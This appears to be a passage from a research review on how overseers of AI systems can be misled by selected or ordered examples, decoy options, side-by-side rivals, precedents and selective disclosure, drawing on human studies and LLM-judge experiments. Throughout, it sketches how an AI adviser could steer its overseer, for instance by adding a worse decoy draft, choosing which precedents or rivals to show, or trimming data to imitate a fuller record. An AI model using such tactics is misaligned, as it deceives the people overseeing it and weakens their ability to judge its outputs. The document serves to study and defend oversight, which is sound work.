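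Each person then went through 15 cases, each shown with the AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was likely to be, and a heat map. They rated how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. They also completed a 30-item questionnaire about their trust in the system as a whole.

The researchers compared these answers with six measures of the AI's real performance, including its accuracy on the cases each person saw, its precision (the share of its melanoma warnings that were right) and its recall (the share of melanomas it caught). The choice of measure matters because an AI can have high accuracy and still miss many melanomas if most lesions are harmless. Someone whose trust matched its accuracy would then overestimate its recall.

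Positive and negative examples did not differ in their effect on trust or calibration. Only the limitations introduction affected calibration with any regularity, and only on the case-by-case ratings. Compared with people who saw no examples, the group given this introduction differed significantly in calibration on three of the six measures for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. On the questionnaire about the whole system, the differences disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how trusting people had been beforehand.

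This is some reassurance for the manager, since two impressive cases at the start of a supplier's presentation may not change his opinion of the system much. The finding is evidence against any claim that a few hand-picked examples will reliably steer an overseer, especially a claim based on small experiments like those with Pong and simulated driving.

But the study's "positive" and "negative" examples were confident and unconfident predictions, not successes and failures, and a confident prediction can be wrong. Before they started, participants could also flick through further predictions while getting used to the screen, and typically did so 13 times, which may have diluted the introduction's effect. And a layperson can't tell by looking whether the AI has judged a mole correctly, whereas anyone can see an agent walk into lava. The limitations introduction, the only one that had some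 effect, was also the only one that showed the AI making a mistake a layperson could recognise, by changing its diagnosis when a photograph was turned round. That fits what Leemann and colleagues found with clear-cut cases, but this reading is tentative because the limitations group did not differ significantly from the full-disclosure group, which saw everything except the altered pictures.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people met during the task mattered more than the introduction. Each person received one of five sets of 15 cases. The set explained on average 30.6% of the variation in how well calibrated people's case-by-case trust was, and the introduction explained a further 3.2%. Much of that gap may be arithmetic. If the AI's recall is 50% in one set and 70% in another, and everyone gives a trust rating of 70, calibration will differ by 20 points between the sets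 even though the cases haven't changed anyone's trust. The set explained 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves and the introduction another 5.4%, so the two had a similar influence on trust.

The researchers also did not find that people became better calibrated as they worked through the cases. This is less surprising given that participants never learned which predictions were correct.

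### Strengths first or weaknesses first

Someone who can't change which examples people see may still be able to change their order. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) asked students to check whether kitchen staff were following a list of rules, such as a limit on how often they used pineapples. Students searched 30 cooking videos with an AI tool that recognised some ingredients well and others badly. Four rules relied on what the tool did well and four on what it did badly. Everyone got the same rules, but about half saw the tool's strengths first and the rest its weaknesses.

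Among the 110 students in the analysis, those who saw the tool's strengths first gave significantly more wrong answers about the rules. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at. Each effect accounted for roughly 6% of the variation between students. Nourani and colleagues attribute both to anchoring, in which people revise a first impression too little.

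Explanations of the tool's answers didn't remove the bias. They made students more confident when predicting what the tool would recognise, though students were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations.

Later experiments found smaller effects. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Between two batches of ten reviews, most participants looked for mistakes in eight of the AI's answers and learned whether each answer was right. Some saw the good answers first, some saw the bad ones first, and some saw them in random order. The order had no significant effect on how much people relied on the AI afterwards.

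One result does point towards anchoring. Among people who saw the bad answers first, the share of their own mistakes that they corrected when the AI was right (relative AI reliance) fell from 0.43 to 0.29, but the drop was not significant in a follow-up test.

The exercise also happened to be unrepresentative, because the AI got half of the eight cases wrong, a far higher error rate than in the main task. Yet people's estimates of its accuracy hardly changed. Before the exercise, they thought the AI got about six reviews in ten right, which was already too low, and afterwards the average estimate in each group was still between 5.6 and 6.1 out of ten. Like the skin-lesion study, this suggests that a short, skewed sample doesn't always change people's overall impression.

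*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether the order of successes and failures matters, with 713 people across two experiments. Participants saw heavily blurred photographs in which a supposed AI had drawn a box around a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, everyone saw the same 40 pictures, and the box was right on 60% of them. For some people the AI's accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through, while for others it fell from 80% to 40%.

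People who saw most of the AI's errors early were slightly less likely to go along with its wrong boxes, and only when the face was hard to find. On those pictures, their final box overlapped with the AI's wrong one by 19% on average, compared with 24% for people who saw most of the errors late. The early group saw three-quarters of its wrong boxes in the first half of the session, and these figures cover the whole session, so they don't show that early errors made people warier later. The two groups rated the AI's accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically. In the second experiment, participants believed that the AI had been updated between two sessions. How well it had done before the update made no difference to how often they agreed with it afterwards, perhaps because hearing of the update led them to judge it afresh.

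Differences between the tasks may explain why order mattered more in the kitchen. Pesenti and colleagues point out that the students chose which videos to inspect and could not correct the tool. A student who already trusted the tool could accept its search results and move on, so a good first impression could lead directly to less checking. With the blurred faces, participants had to look afresh at every picture, and the evidence was on the screen. If that is the reason, order is more of a risk for an overseer who reads a system's transcripts until she decides she has seen enough than for one who must give a verdict on each.

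The face experiments also did not test a risk that their researchers mention. In real systems of this kind, the machine selects the items a person reviews, usually by how uncertain it is about them. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso argued in 2020 that this favours items that are easy to learn, and so may mislead people into trusting the model too much. Pesenti and colleagues were partly motivated by that argument, but they fixed which pictures people saw and varied only when the errors appeared.

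## Do precedents and side-by-side comparisons change the verdict on an output?

When the loan officer judges one recommendation, she may also see a rival recommendation from a second AI system, or precedents, which are past applications shown with the bank's decision on each. (The three defaulters weren't precedents in this sense, since their records showed what the borrowers did, not what the bank decided.) A rival or a precedent could change her verdict on the same recommendation.

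Psychologists have described two ways that comparisons can change a verdict. In the contrast effect, a thing looks worse beside something better, and vice versa. In the decoy effect, adding an inferior third option makes one of the original two look better than the other.

Researchers have looked for both effects in people and in language models. This evidence applies only by analogy to an AI that picks its own comparisons.

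### How a decoy works

In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters. One task was to hire a nurse for a job where two kinds of experience counted equally.

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 6 years |
| B | 6 years | 3 years |
| C (the decoy) | 2 years | 5 years |

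A and B are evenly matched. C is worse than A on both counts but better than B on patient care. Since A is a better hire than C, adding C to the list shouldn't affect the choice between A and B. Yet GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both chose the candidate in A's position more often when the list included a decoy like C. This happened in all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and in five with GPT-4. In the sixth, GPT-4 showed the effect once the researchers gave the decoy the same degree as the candidate it was meant to help.

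Adding a candidate who was worse than both rivals made little difference, which suggests that being worse than only one rival matters more than making the list longer. Warning the models about the effect didn't remove it. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit this by submitting a second, weaker CV. An AI could do the same by offering its overseer three drafts, one of them a slightly worse copy of its favourite.

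The evidence for people is mixed. Valkanova and Yordanov cite both failed attempts to replicate the decoy effect and work that reproduced it by keeping to the original design. *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analysed logs of 2,685 web searches. People were more likely to click on a document, and rated it more useful, if a similar but clearly less relevant one appeared in the same results. The decoys were not assigned at random, so other differences between the results could explain some of this. The paper also describes an experiment by Eickhoff in which crowd workers grading documents for relevance gave an irrelevant document a higher grade when a distinctly worse one appeared with it. Someone grading AI output might do a similar task.

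A decoy probably has to be visibly worse than the option it helps. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested a commercial model that gives a probability to each option on a list, for instance when sorting customers' messages to a bank by topic. Adding an option that resembled the leading wrong answer took probability away from that answer, shifting the odds towards the right answer by about as much as a move from 50% to 52.5%. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found a shift of the same size when LLM judges picked the best of three answers. A near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled, although the effect was smaller in comparisons of choices on the same prompt. An AI that padded a list with equally good versions of its favourite option could therefore make that option less likely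 to be chosen.

Comparing options can bias a judgement and still make it more accurate. When Rajput and colleagues asked the model a separate yes-or-no question about each option, the other options no longer influenced its judgement, but it picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often.

Models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also sensitive to context. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested 12 models on 140,000 product choices. Surrounding cues substantially changed what every model chose, and neither greater size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect.

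### Rivals on the same screen

People grade an AI output very slightly lower when a stronger one appears beside it. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score Japanese translations of English texts from 0 to 100, with one to four translations on the screen at once. Nine machine-translation systems and one human had produced the translations. The researchers compared the scores the same translation received when it appeared beside stronger and weaker ones. Stronger translations lowered its score by about 0.5 points on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1.4 points depending on how many translations were on the screen and how the researchers measured their strength.

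Half a point is small compared with the 17 to 20 points by which two translators typically differed over the same translation. But averaging many scores reduces random disagreement without reducing a consistent bias. With three translations on the screen, two systems finished only 0.1 points apart, so a supplier who could choose which rivals appeared beside it might overtake a close competitor. Zouhar and colleagues picked the translations for each screen at random, which spreads the bias roughly evenly, and they consider its practical impact negligible. They recommend showing three translations at once because translators then worked faster and disagreed less.

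Showing an output alongside others may affect its score more than how good the others are. The ten translation sources averaged 72.9 points when translators saw one translation at a time and between 76.8 and 79.7 when they saw several. But each set-up had different people scoring the same document, so the gap may partly reflect who did the grading.

Choosing a rival that closely resembles the output under review has a clearer effect. The evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models, and vote for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site gives each model a single score, which implies how often it should beat any other model. Bakshi and colleagues checked these predictions against 1.8 million votes and found that when two models are closely related, the higher-scored one wins more often than the scores imply.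 For example, the scores implied that yi-large-preview had a 55% chance of beating its sibling yi-large, but it won 65% of the 229 votes that picked a winner between them. In general, when two versions of one model competed, the log-odds of the higher-scored version winning were 1.37 times as large as predicted.

They attribute this to voters judging near-copies on the few details that differ. Versions of the same model also tied more often, in 44% of votes compared with 35% for unrelated models. So when voters could tell two versions apart, they tended to agree on which was better.

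If the supplier shows the manager the new version beside the old one when he is deciding whether to accept an update, the new version will probably win by more than its results against other companies' systems would suggest. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, but it doesn't make a worse version win.

### Standards that rise over months

An overseer also judges an output by a standard formed from everything she has seen before. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked for changes in voters' standards on Chatbot Arena. They analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed.

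For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that appeared often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But voters' preferences between models held steady, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend.

A simple model shows how both can be true. Suppose a voter sees answers of quality $q_a$ and $q_b$ and accepts an answer only if its quality reaches a threshold $r$. She votes "both are bad" when

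$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r.$$

If the answers are worth 6 and 4 and her threshold is 5, she votes for the first. If her threshold rises to 7, she rejects both, although she still thinks the first is better.

Voters were no harsher on a pair after a battle with a stronger model, so the data don't support the obvious explanation that voters contrast each pair with whatever they saw last. When the researchers compared each voter only with themselves, verdicts were slightly milder after a battle with a strong model.

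The change was slower than that. Votes from the same network address became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Harder prompts don't explain the change either, since the share also rose on easy prompts in English. Chen, Zheng and Zhu think people got used to better AI. That would be a contrast effect over months, but the logs don't record which other AI systems voters had used. We also can't tell from the logs whether people raised their threshold or just looked harder for mistakes.

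Someone who tracked "both are bad" votes for individual models would have drawn the wrong conclusion from this drift. Of the 18 unchanged models with enough data, 17 appeared to be getting significantly worse. The researchers corrected this by using other unchanged models as fixed references:

1. For each model, they took only the votes on pairs that didn't include it.
2. They measured how much the "both are bad" share on those pairs changed from month to month.
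3. They subtracted those changes from the results for the model's own pairs.

For example, if the share rose by seven points on one model's pairs and by six points on the other models' pairs, only one point could be evidence about that model. Across the 18 models, the correction cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, so most of the drift was common to all of them. Three models still had a significant upward trend, and one had a downward trend.

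### A comparison left off the screen

An overseer can also go wrong because the display leaves out a comparison she needs. For example, Correll and colleagues built a bar-exam model that failed every Black man. The full display gave the model's accuracy, 93.7%, but left out the 94.8% that passing everyone would have scored. The model therefore made about 11 more mistakes per thousand candidates than passing everyone would have.

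The experiment had three groups of 27 or 28 people. The first group saw basic information about the model, the candidate's profile and the prediction. The second also saw the accuracy statistics. The third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and the three similar past candidates.

People who saw everything were the most easily misled. They scored 89.3% on the study's measure of over-reliance, compared with 75.3% for the other two groups. Their trust score was 25.3, against 16.8 for people who saw only the basics, and they were the most satisfied with the explanation. More information also made people less likely to notice the discrimination. In the basic group, 12 of the 28 participants mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either other group. Nobody fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

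The middle group gives the best indication of how the accuracy figure affected people without its comparison. On a seven-point scale, they rated the model's racial fairness at 4.8, the same as people who saw the full display, while the basic group rated it at 3.9. But their trust score of 20.1 wasn't significantly different from either other group's, and they agreed with the model less often than people who saw the full display. So the accuracy statistics may have made the model look fairer, while the charts and similar candidates seem to have done more to make people follow it. No group saw the 94.8% figure, so we don't know whether supplying the missing comparison would have helped.

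### Precedents and language models

A precedent has two parts, the facts of the past case and the decision someone made on it. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed each part separately to see its effect. Their main experiment used 65 made-up customer requests under paraphrased versions of nine real company and government policies. Each request was a close call that the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in some trial runs and refused in others.

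A customer wanted a refund for a computer game after an update removed a feature the shop had advertised. He had bought it nine days earlier and played it for three hours. The policy guaranteed a refund only within 14 days and under two hours of play, and left other requests to the reviewer's discretion. DeepSeek saw his request alongside three nearly identical past requests that the policy gave good reason to refuse. It refused his request six times out of six when the past requests were recorded as refused. When the researchers changed the recorded decisions to approvals, it approved his request six times out of six and cited the "similar past cases".

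The table shows how often DeepSeek approved requests across the whole experiment. Without any precedents, it approved 55.1%.

| Recorded decision | Past facts favour approval | Past facts favour refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| Not shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Refused | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the precedents' recorded decisions from refusals to approvals raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points on average. This resembles anchoring, because the new decision moves towards the earlier ones. The facts of the precedents had the opposite effect. When no decisions were shown, the approval rate was 26.2 points lower with precedents that deserved approval than with precedents that deserved refusal, perhaps because a customer who played for three hours looks worse beside three who played for less than two. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, showed both effects on the same requests,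 at 32.7 and 21.0 points. A third, Claude Haiku 5.5, also followed the recorded decisions in a separate experiment with invented policies, but that experiment didn't isolate the effect of the facts.

The 41.7-point figure overstates what someone could achieve with correctly decided precedents. If the recorded decisions match the facts, the choice is between the 44.1% and 28.7% approval rates in the table, which are about 15 points apart and both below the rate with no precedents. To raise approval to 73.6%, someone would need past requests that were approved but should have been refused. Any large archive of real decisions probably contains some of those, and someone who showed only those would still be showing genuine records.

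Yao and colleagues ran several checks on these effects:

- The facts might simply have helped DeepSeek see what was wrong with a request. But three people who judged 40 of the requests would have approved some and refused others, and the effect of the facts was about the same on both groups (24.6 and 23.3 points). On requests that deserved approval, it therefore pushed DeepSeek towards the wrong answer.
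- When the precedents were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing the recorded decisions moved approval by only 9.0 points, with an interval that reached zero. The effect of the facts was still 22.3 points.
- On requests that DeepSeek always refused without precedents, the recorded decisions had no detectable effect. The precedents in this test came from other requests, though, which weakens the effect anyway.
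- Letting DeepSeek reason before answering didn't remove the influence of recorded decisions. In a paired test on the invented policies, it was 37.5 points with reasoning and 55.1 without.

So recorded decisions matter most when the new case is a close call and the earlier cases are very similar to it. A nearest-neighbour search is designed to find those similar cases.

The researchers also tested a way to repair a faulty archive. They first reversed a quarter of its recorded decisions, which pulled new decisions toward the errors by 18.3 points when the errors were random and by 40.2 points when they were in the cases that the search ranked highest. They then had a language model decide each past case again from its facts before DeepSeek saw it. This removed most of the pull, but the language model made errors of its own. On the planned measure, which counted those errors too, the repair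 fell short of the 70% reduction that the researchers were aiming for.

These models were deciding customers' requests, so the results apply only by analogy to LLM judges that grade another AI's work. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It found that showing an LLM judge an earlier score for the same item biased the judge's own score. Yao and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which language models rated documents as less relevant after seeing highly relevant ones, another case of the contrast effect.

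### Human judges and child-welfare screeners

Human judges show similar biases. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists experiments with made-up cases in which jurors and professional judges showed both anchoring and contrast effects. Court records also contain signs of anchoring. Both effects therefore run in the same direction in people and language models. Their sizes are harder to compare, because the review doesn't give effect sizes for these studies, and Yao and colleagues tested their precedents only on language models.

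Anchors may influence judges less in real courts than in these experiments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a randomised trial in which some judges received an algorithm's recommendations before deciding whether to release defendants until trial. Those judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but their rates of wrongly predicting reoffending didn't differ significantly from those of judges who decided without them. The trial tested recommendations rather than precedents, so it is only indirect evidence.

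A group of child-welfare staff turned down a display of past cases before anyone could measure its effect. In *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021), researchers worked with 19 staff in a Colorado county who decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate, usually after five to ten minutes of discussion. The county was introducing a model that scores each child's risk from 1 to 20, and the researchers designed several displays to go with the score. One used a nearest-neighbour search to find similar past cases and showed each child's history on a timeline, including any investigations and removals from home. The researchers hoped this would help the staff trust the model.

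Some staff had earlier said they would like to see similar cases, while others thought they wouldn't have time to read them. When they saw the design, they worried that it would lead to bad decisions. Their training discouraged them from judging a child by past cases that seemed similar, because doing so could introduce bias or become self-fulfilling. If they investigated a family because the authorities had removed children from similar families, they might be more likely to remove this child too, and the removal would then appear as a precedent for the next family. The researchers left the display out of their user study, although county officials thought it could help them investigate odd predictions afterwards.

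The staff's objection applies to the model's risk score as well as the display. The score predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years, so it too relies on past decisions, though it doesn't show them. The loan officer's archive has a similar weakness if it records only whether the bank approved each applicant. Repayment records would let her check those decisions, but only for the applicants the bank approved.

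## Can overseers correct for the fact that the examples were selected?

Suppose the loan officer knows the bank has records of 40 past borrowers who closely resembled the applicant. Either 18 or 32 of them defaulted, and she thinks the two numbers are equally likely. The screen shows her three of the 40, and all three defaulted.

If a computer picked the three borrowers at random, seeing three defaulters is strong evidence that 32 of the 40 defaulted rather than 18. Of the 9,880 possible sets of three borrowers, 4,960 contain only defaulters if 32 defaulted, and 816 do if 18 defaulted. Three defaulters are therefore about six times as likely if 32 defaulted, and her belief that 32 did should rise from 50% to 86%. But if the AI would have shown three defaulters either way, she learns nothing from the display, and her belief should stay at 50%.

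Usually she won't know which of these happened. Let $q$ be the probability she gives to the AI having picked defaulters on purpose. By Bayes' rule, her belief should then be

$$P(32 \mid \text{three defaulters}) = \frac{q + 0.502(1-q)}{2q + 0.585(1-q)},$$

where 0.502 is the chance that a random draw gives three defaulters if 32 defaulted, and 0.585 is that chance plus the 0.083 chance if 18 did. A one-in-four suspicion brings her belief down from 86% to 67%, and a suspicion of one in two brings it down to 58%.

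So she can correct for selection without seeing the other 37 borrowers, but only if she thinks to ask how these three were chosen and has some idea of the answer.

### Why silence should be bad news

Economists have an argument, known as unravelling, that hiding evidence shouldn't help whoever hides it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Suppose, for example, that the AI has one true figure, a risk band from 1 to 5 for borrowers like this applicant, and that each band is equally likely. The AI can show the officer the figure or leave the screen blank, but it can't change the figure. Its training rewards it for making the officer think the risk is high.

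1. If the AI never showed the band, the officer would assume the average, 3. An AI holding a 4 or a 5 would therefore do better to show it.
2. A blank screen now means 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so an AI holding a 3 would do better to show it.
3. A blank screen now means 1 or 2, which average 1.5, so an AI holding a 2 would show that as well.
4. A blank screen can now only mean 1.

An officer who treats every blank as the lowest band therefore learns the truth without anyone forcing the AI to disclose it. This argument depends on several assumptions, some of which fail for the officer who is shown three defaulters.

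| Assumption | Does it hold for the loan officer? |
|---|---|
| The adviser can't fake the evidence | Yes, because the bank's records are accurate |
| The adviser can show everything at little cost | No, because the screen has room for three borrowers |
| The overseer knows which way the adviser wants to push her | Perhaps not, since the AI might favour refusals, approvals or neither |
| She knows how much evidence the adviser holds | Only if someone tells her the size of the pool |
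| She reads missing evidence as bad for the adviser's case, and the adviser expects this | Experiments have to settle this |

Even if the screen can't fit every example, an overseer who knows the size of the pool may still be able to correct for the AI's selection. Suppose she knows that either 18 or 32 of the 40 borrowers defaulted. If the AI shows her 19 defaulters, she can conclude that 32 defaulted, however the AI picked them. Not knowing the size of the pool is a more serious problem than limited space.

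### When the overseer doesn't know how much evidence exists

Suppose there might be 80 close borrowers instead of 40. If 45% of the 80 defaulted, the AI has records of 36 who defaulted and 44 who repaid. It can show her only 32 of the defaulters and eight of those who repaid. She would see the same thing if there were only 40 borrowers, 80% of them had defaulted, and the AI showed her the complete record.

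Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, shows that this kind of imitation is an adviser's best strategy when it has a lot of data and the overseer doesn't know how much. The adviser drops observations until the rest look like the full data from a state of the world that suits it better. The officer sees a large sample that includes contrary cases, and without a rival adviser to produce the missing ones, she can't tell whether it is complete. If she thought beforehand that the honest pool of 40 and the trimmed pool of 80 were equally likely, she should still think so afterwards. Seeing a few borrowers who repaid therefore doesn't prove that the AI has shown her a fair sample.

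Imitation also hurts honest advisers. If an AI shows its complete record of 40 borrowers, 32 of whom defaulted, the overseer will doubt it as much as she doubts the imitator. In Gao's model, only advisers with a lot of data and a weak case gain compared with full openness. Those with little data or a strong case show everything and still face scepticism. The more certain the overseer is about how much data the adviser has, the less room there is for imitation. If she knows the exact amount and the adviser is able to show everything, she learns the truth.

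Gao builds on a simpler case that Ronald Dye analysed in 1985, in which the adviser has either one piece of evidence or none. An adviser with bad evidence can keep quiet and be mistaken for one with no evidence. Similarly, a loan officer who sees no similar cases might conclude that the bank has none.

Advisers can also create new evidence and report only the results they like. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models an adviser that runs one public test and may then run more in private. If everyone knows that it can run at most two more, it can show that it is hiding nothing by running two uninformative tests and publishing both. If the overseer doesn't know the maximum, the adviser can't prove this. It may then lose credibility if the overseer is uncertain enough about the maximum and selective reporting could have helped the adviser.

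Their main example is drug companies that conceal unfavourable trial results or delay reporting them. They cite a finding that only about 41% of the trials due to report to the US regulator in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline, so a legal duty to disclose doesn't ensure that people see everything.

### Do people treat silence as bad news?

These models assume that overseers reason correctly about what an adviser has left out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a game like the risk-band example. A computer gave one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5, and the sender either reported it truthfully or said nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for an accurate guess, and the sender earned more when the guess was high.

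In the working-paper version of Jin and colleagues' study, 324 people, mostly undergraduates, each played 45 rounds. Senders reported over 90% of 4s and 5s and about 80% of 3s, but only 44.5% of 2s and 11% of 1s. If unravelling had been complete, senders would have reported every 2.

Hiding a 2 made sense because receivers were too trusting. Among players who kept the same role throughout and got no feedback, the hidden numbers averaged 1.73, but receivers guessed 2.24 on average. Senders understood how receivers would react and predicted an average guess of 2.27. Receivers were worse at judging senders. They thought senders reported about 27% of 2s, when senders actually reported 42%, so they guessed too high when a sender reported nothing.

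Experience helped only when it came with feedback. The table shows the last 15 rounds.

| Version of the game | Average hidden number | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Same role throughout, no feedback | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| Changing roles, no feedback | 1.67 | 2.09 |
| Changing roles, true number shown after every round | 1.46 | 1.50 |

Players who learned the true number after each round had almost stopped over-guessing by the end. Without feedback, players who switched roles were still too trusting as receivers, even though most had played the sender within a few rounds and had presumably hidden low numbers themselves. In another task, multiplying the stakes by ten left receivers' percentage losses about the same. Showing players how often everyone in their session had reported each number didn't improve their guesses either.

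The loan officer can't easily get the kind of feedback that worked, because applicants she refuses leave no repayment record. She therefore can't learn from the refusals the AI persuaded her to make.

Even where outcomes are available, a long record may not fully protect the overseer. Sood and Best (2025), in *Frequentist Persuasion*, model an overseer who ignores the adviser's motives and relies on a random sample of past messages and what turned out to be true. As the sample grows, her reading of each message approaches the correct one, but the adviser takes this into account when deciding how much to reveal. In their example of a prosecutor persuading a judge, the judge does best with a limited record, because it makes her reactions less predictable and so forces the prosecutor to be more informative.

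A visible gap doesn't seem to make people more suspicious. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) extended the game by giving senders two numbers, so that a receiver might see one number beside a blank. Senders disclosed more bad news because they expected the blank to arouse suspicion, reporting 33.4% of 1s and 2s, compared with 16.5% when they had only one number. But receivers' guesses about hidden numbers stayed close to 3, the average of all the numbers, in both versions.

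### Do people discount the evidence they are shown?

The loan officer sees three real cases rather than a blank screen, so her situation is closer to an experiment by Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. They had 414 students play a game with two urns of lettered balls. In the good urn, 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds, and in the bad urn these shares were reversed. The rest were Bs and Cs. A sender knew which urn was in use, saw balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver one ball in some versions and up to three in others. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was good, and the sender earned more when that estimate was high.

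The researchers varied how many balls the sender could choose from, and everyone knew the number. Receivers who saw an A put the chance of a good urn at 82% on average when the sender had only one ball, and at 64% when the sender had 50. They understood that an A was weaker evidence when the sender had more balls to choose from.

Still, receivers didn't lower their guesses enough. A sample of 50 balls from the bad urn has a 99.5% chance of containing at least one A, so if every sender had shown the best ball available, an A would have been almost worthless as evidence. Some senders didn't show their best ball, which made an A somewhat stronger evidence. Farina and colleagues calculated what receivers should have guessed given how senders actually behaved. When senders had room to select, receivers lowered their guesses for equally good-looking messages by 64% to 80% of the right amount.

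These participants had unusual advantages. They knew the size of the pool and what the sender wanted, and after every round they saw all the balls that had been available. They also had time to learn, because the results come from the last 15 of 30 rounds. When the sender had 50 balls to choose from, the participants' guesses were still 10 to 12 percentage points too high on average.

Selection doesn't always destroy information, though. In theory, a receiver learns more from the best three balls out of ten than from three picked at random, because a sender with the bad urn will struggle to find three As among ten balls. The researchers measured information by the correlation between the true urn and the receiver's guess.

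| Balls the sender could choose from (up to three shown) | Correlation if receivers had guessed correctly | Correlation with their real guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

With ten balls, senders revealed more information than with three, but receivers made little use of it, and the rise from 0.59 to 0.62 wasn't statistically significant. With 50 balls, the messages contained much less information, and receivers missed over half of it. So the danger comes mainly from a pool that is large compared with the number of examples shown, as when a bank has thousands of past loans and a display with room for three. In the theory, showing more examples from the same pool always helps a receiver who reasons correctly, though a busy overseer may not have time to read them.

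Some of the information came from senders who chose not to mislead, even though misleading would have helped them. In the three versions for which the paper gives figures, between 9% and 18% of senders showed their best balls when the urn was good but avoided misleading ones when it was bad. Farina and colleagues call these senders "deception averse". An AI system trained only to win approval would not hold back in this way, so its examples would be less informative than the students' were.

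Averages may also hide large differences between people. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A program then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed. It added numbers from the other side only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

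In one round, participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Anyone who had guessed "above 100" could work out that the two missing numbers were below 100 and had an expected value of 70 each, which makes the right estimate 110. A control group had the same information, but the screen displayed a 70 in place of each missing number. Their average estimate was 109.8, compared with 119.4 for people who had to remember to account for the missing numbers. Over all eight rounds, selection pulled estimates about halfway from the correct answer to the plain average of the visible numbers.

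Many people seem to correct either fully or not at all, rather than halfway. In the main version and two variants of it, Enke found that 60% of people were best described either as correcting fully or as ignoring the missing numbers completely. Jin and colleagues similarly estimated that most of their receivers were close to fully sceptical or fully naive, and Farina's results fit a simple model with those two kinds of people. If overseers divide in this way, the same three defaulters could completely convince one loan officer and have no effect on another.

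Enke also investigated why people go wrong. One possibility is that they know some numbers are missing but can't work out the correction. The other is that the missing numbers never come to mind. Three results favour the second explanation:

- When a computer hid numbers at random, so that there was no selection to correct for, many people still averaged only what they could see.
- Making the visible numbers harder to average led more people to ignore the missing ones, although working out a missing number was just as easy.
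- A reminder on the screen to think about the numbers they couldn't see reduced the error by about half.

That kind of reminder would be easy to add to an overseer's display. Feedback looks less promising for selected examples than it did for blank screens. Enke gave one group feedback on six practice estimates and found no improvement, and Farina's students kept making errors through 30 rounds of feedback. A blank screen may be easier to learn about because it always looks the same, whereas a selected example looks like any other evidence. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, also found that people strongly neglected selection when they learned from the outcomes of other people's investments.

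All of these experiments used balls, numbers or investments, and none had an AI choosing examples for an overseer, so the evidence applies by analogy. The bias may be worse in oversight, where people rarely know how many examples the AI chose from or how it chose them. But a professional who expects to be misled might do better than a student in a laboratory.

### LLM judges and conflicting evidence

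An LLM judge can give a one-sided verdict even when it has evidence from both sides. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave language models factual claims with evidence attached and asked for one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. The main test used 150 claims labeled as having conflicting evidence in a fact-checking dataset. A panel of three models, voting by majority, chose "supported" or "refuted" for 18.7% of them. Four models judging alone did so for 21.3% to 48.0%.

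One of the claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence contradicted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, even though the instructions explained when to use the "conflicting" verdict, forbade the models from picking a side in such cases, and included three demonstrations.

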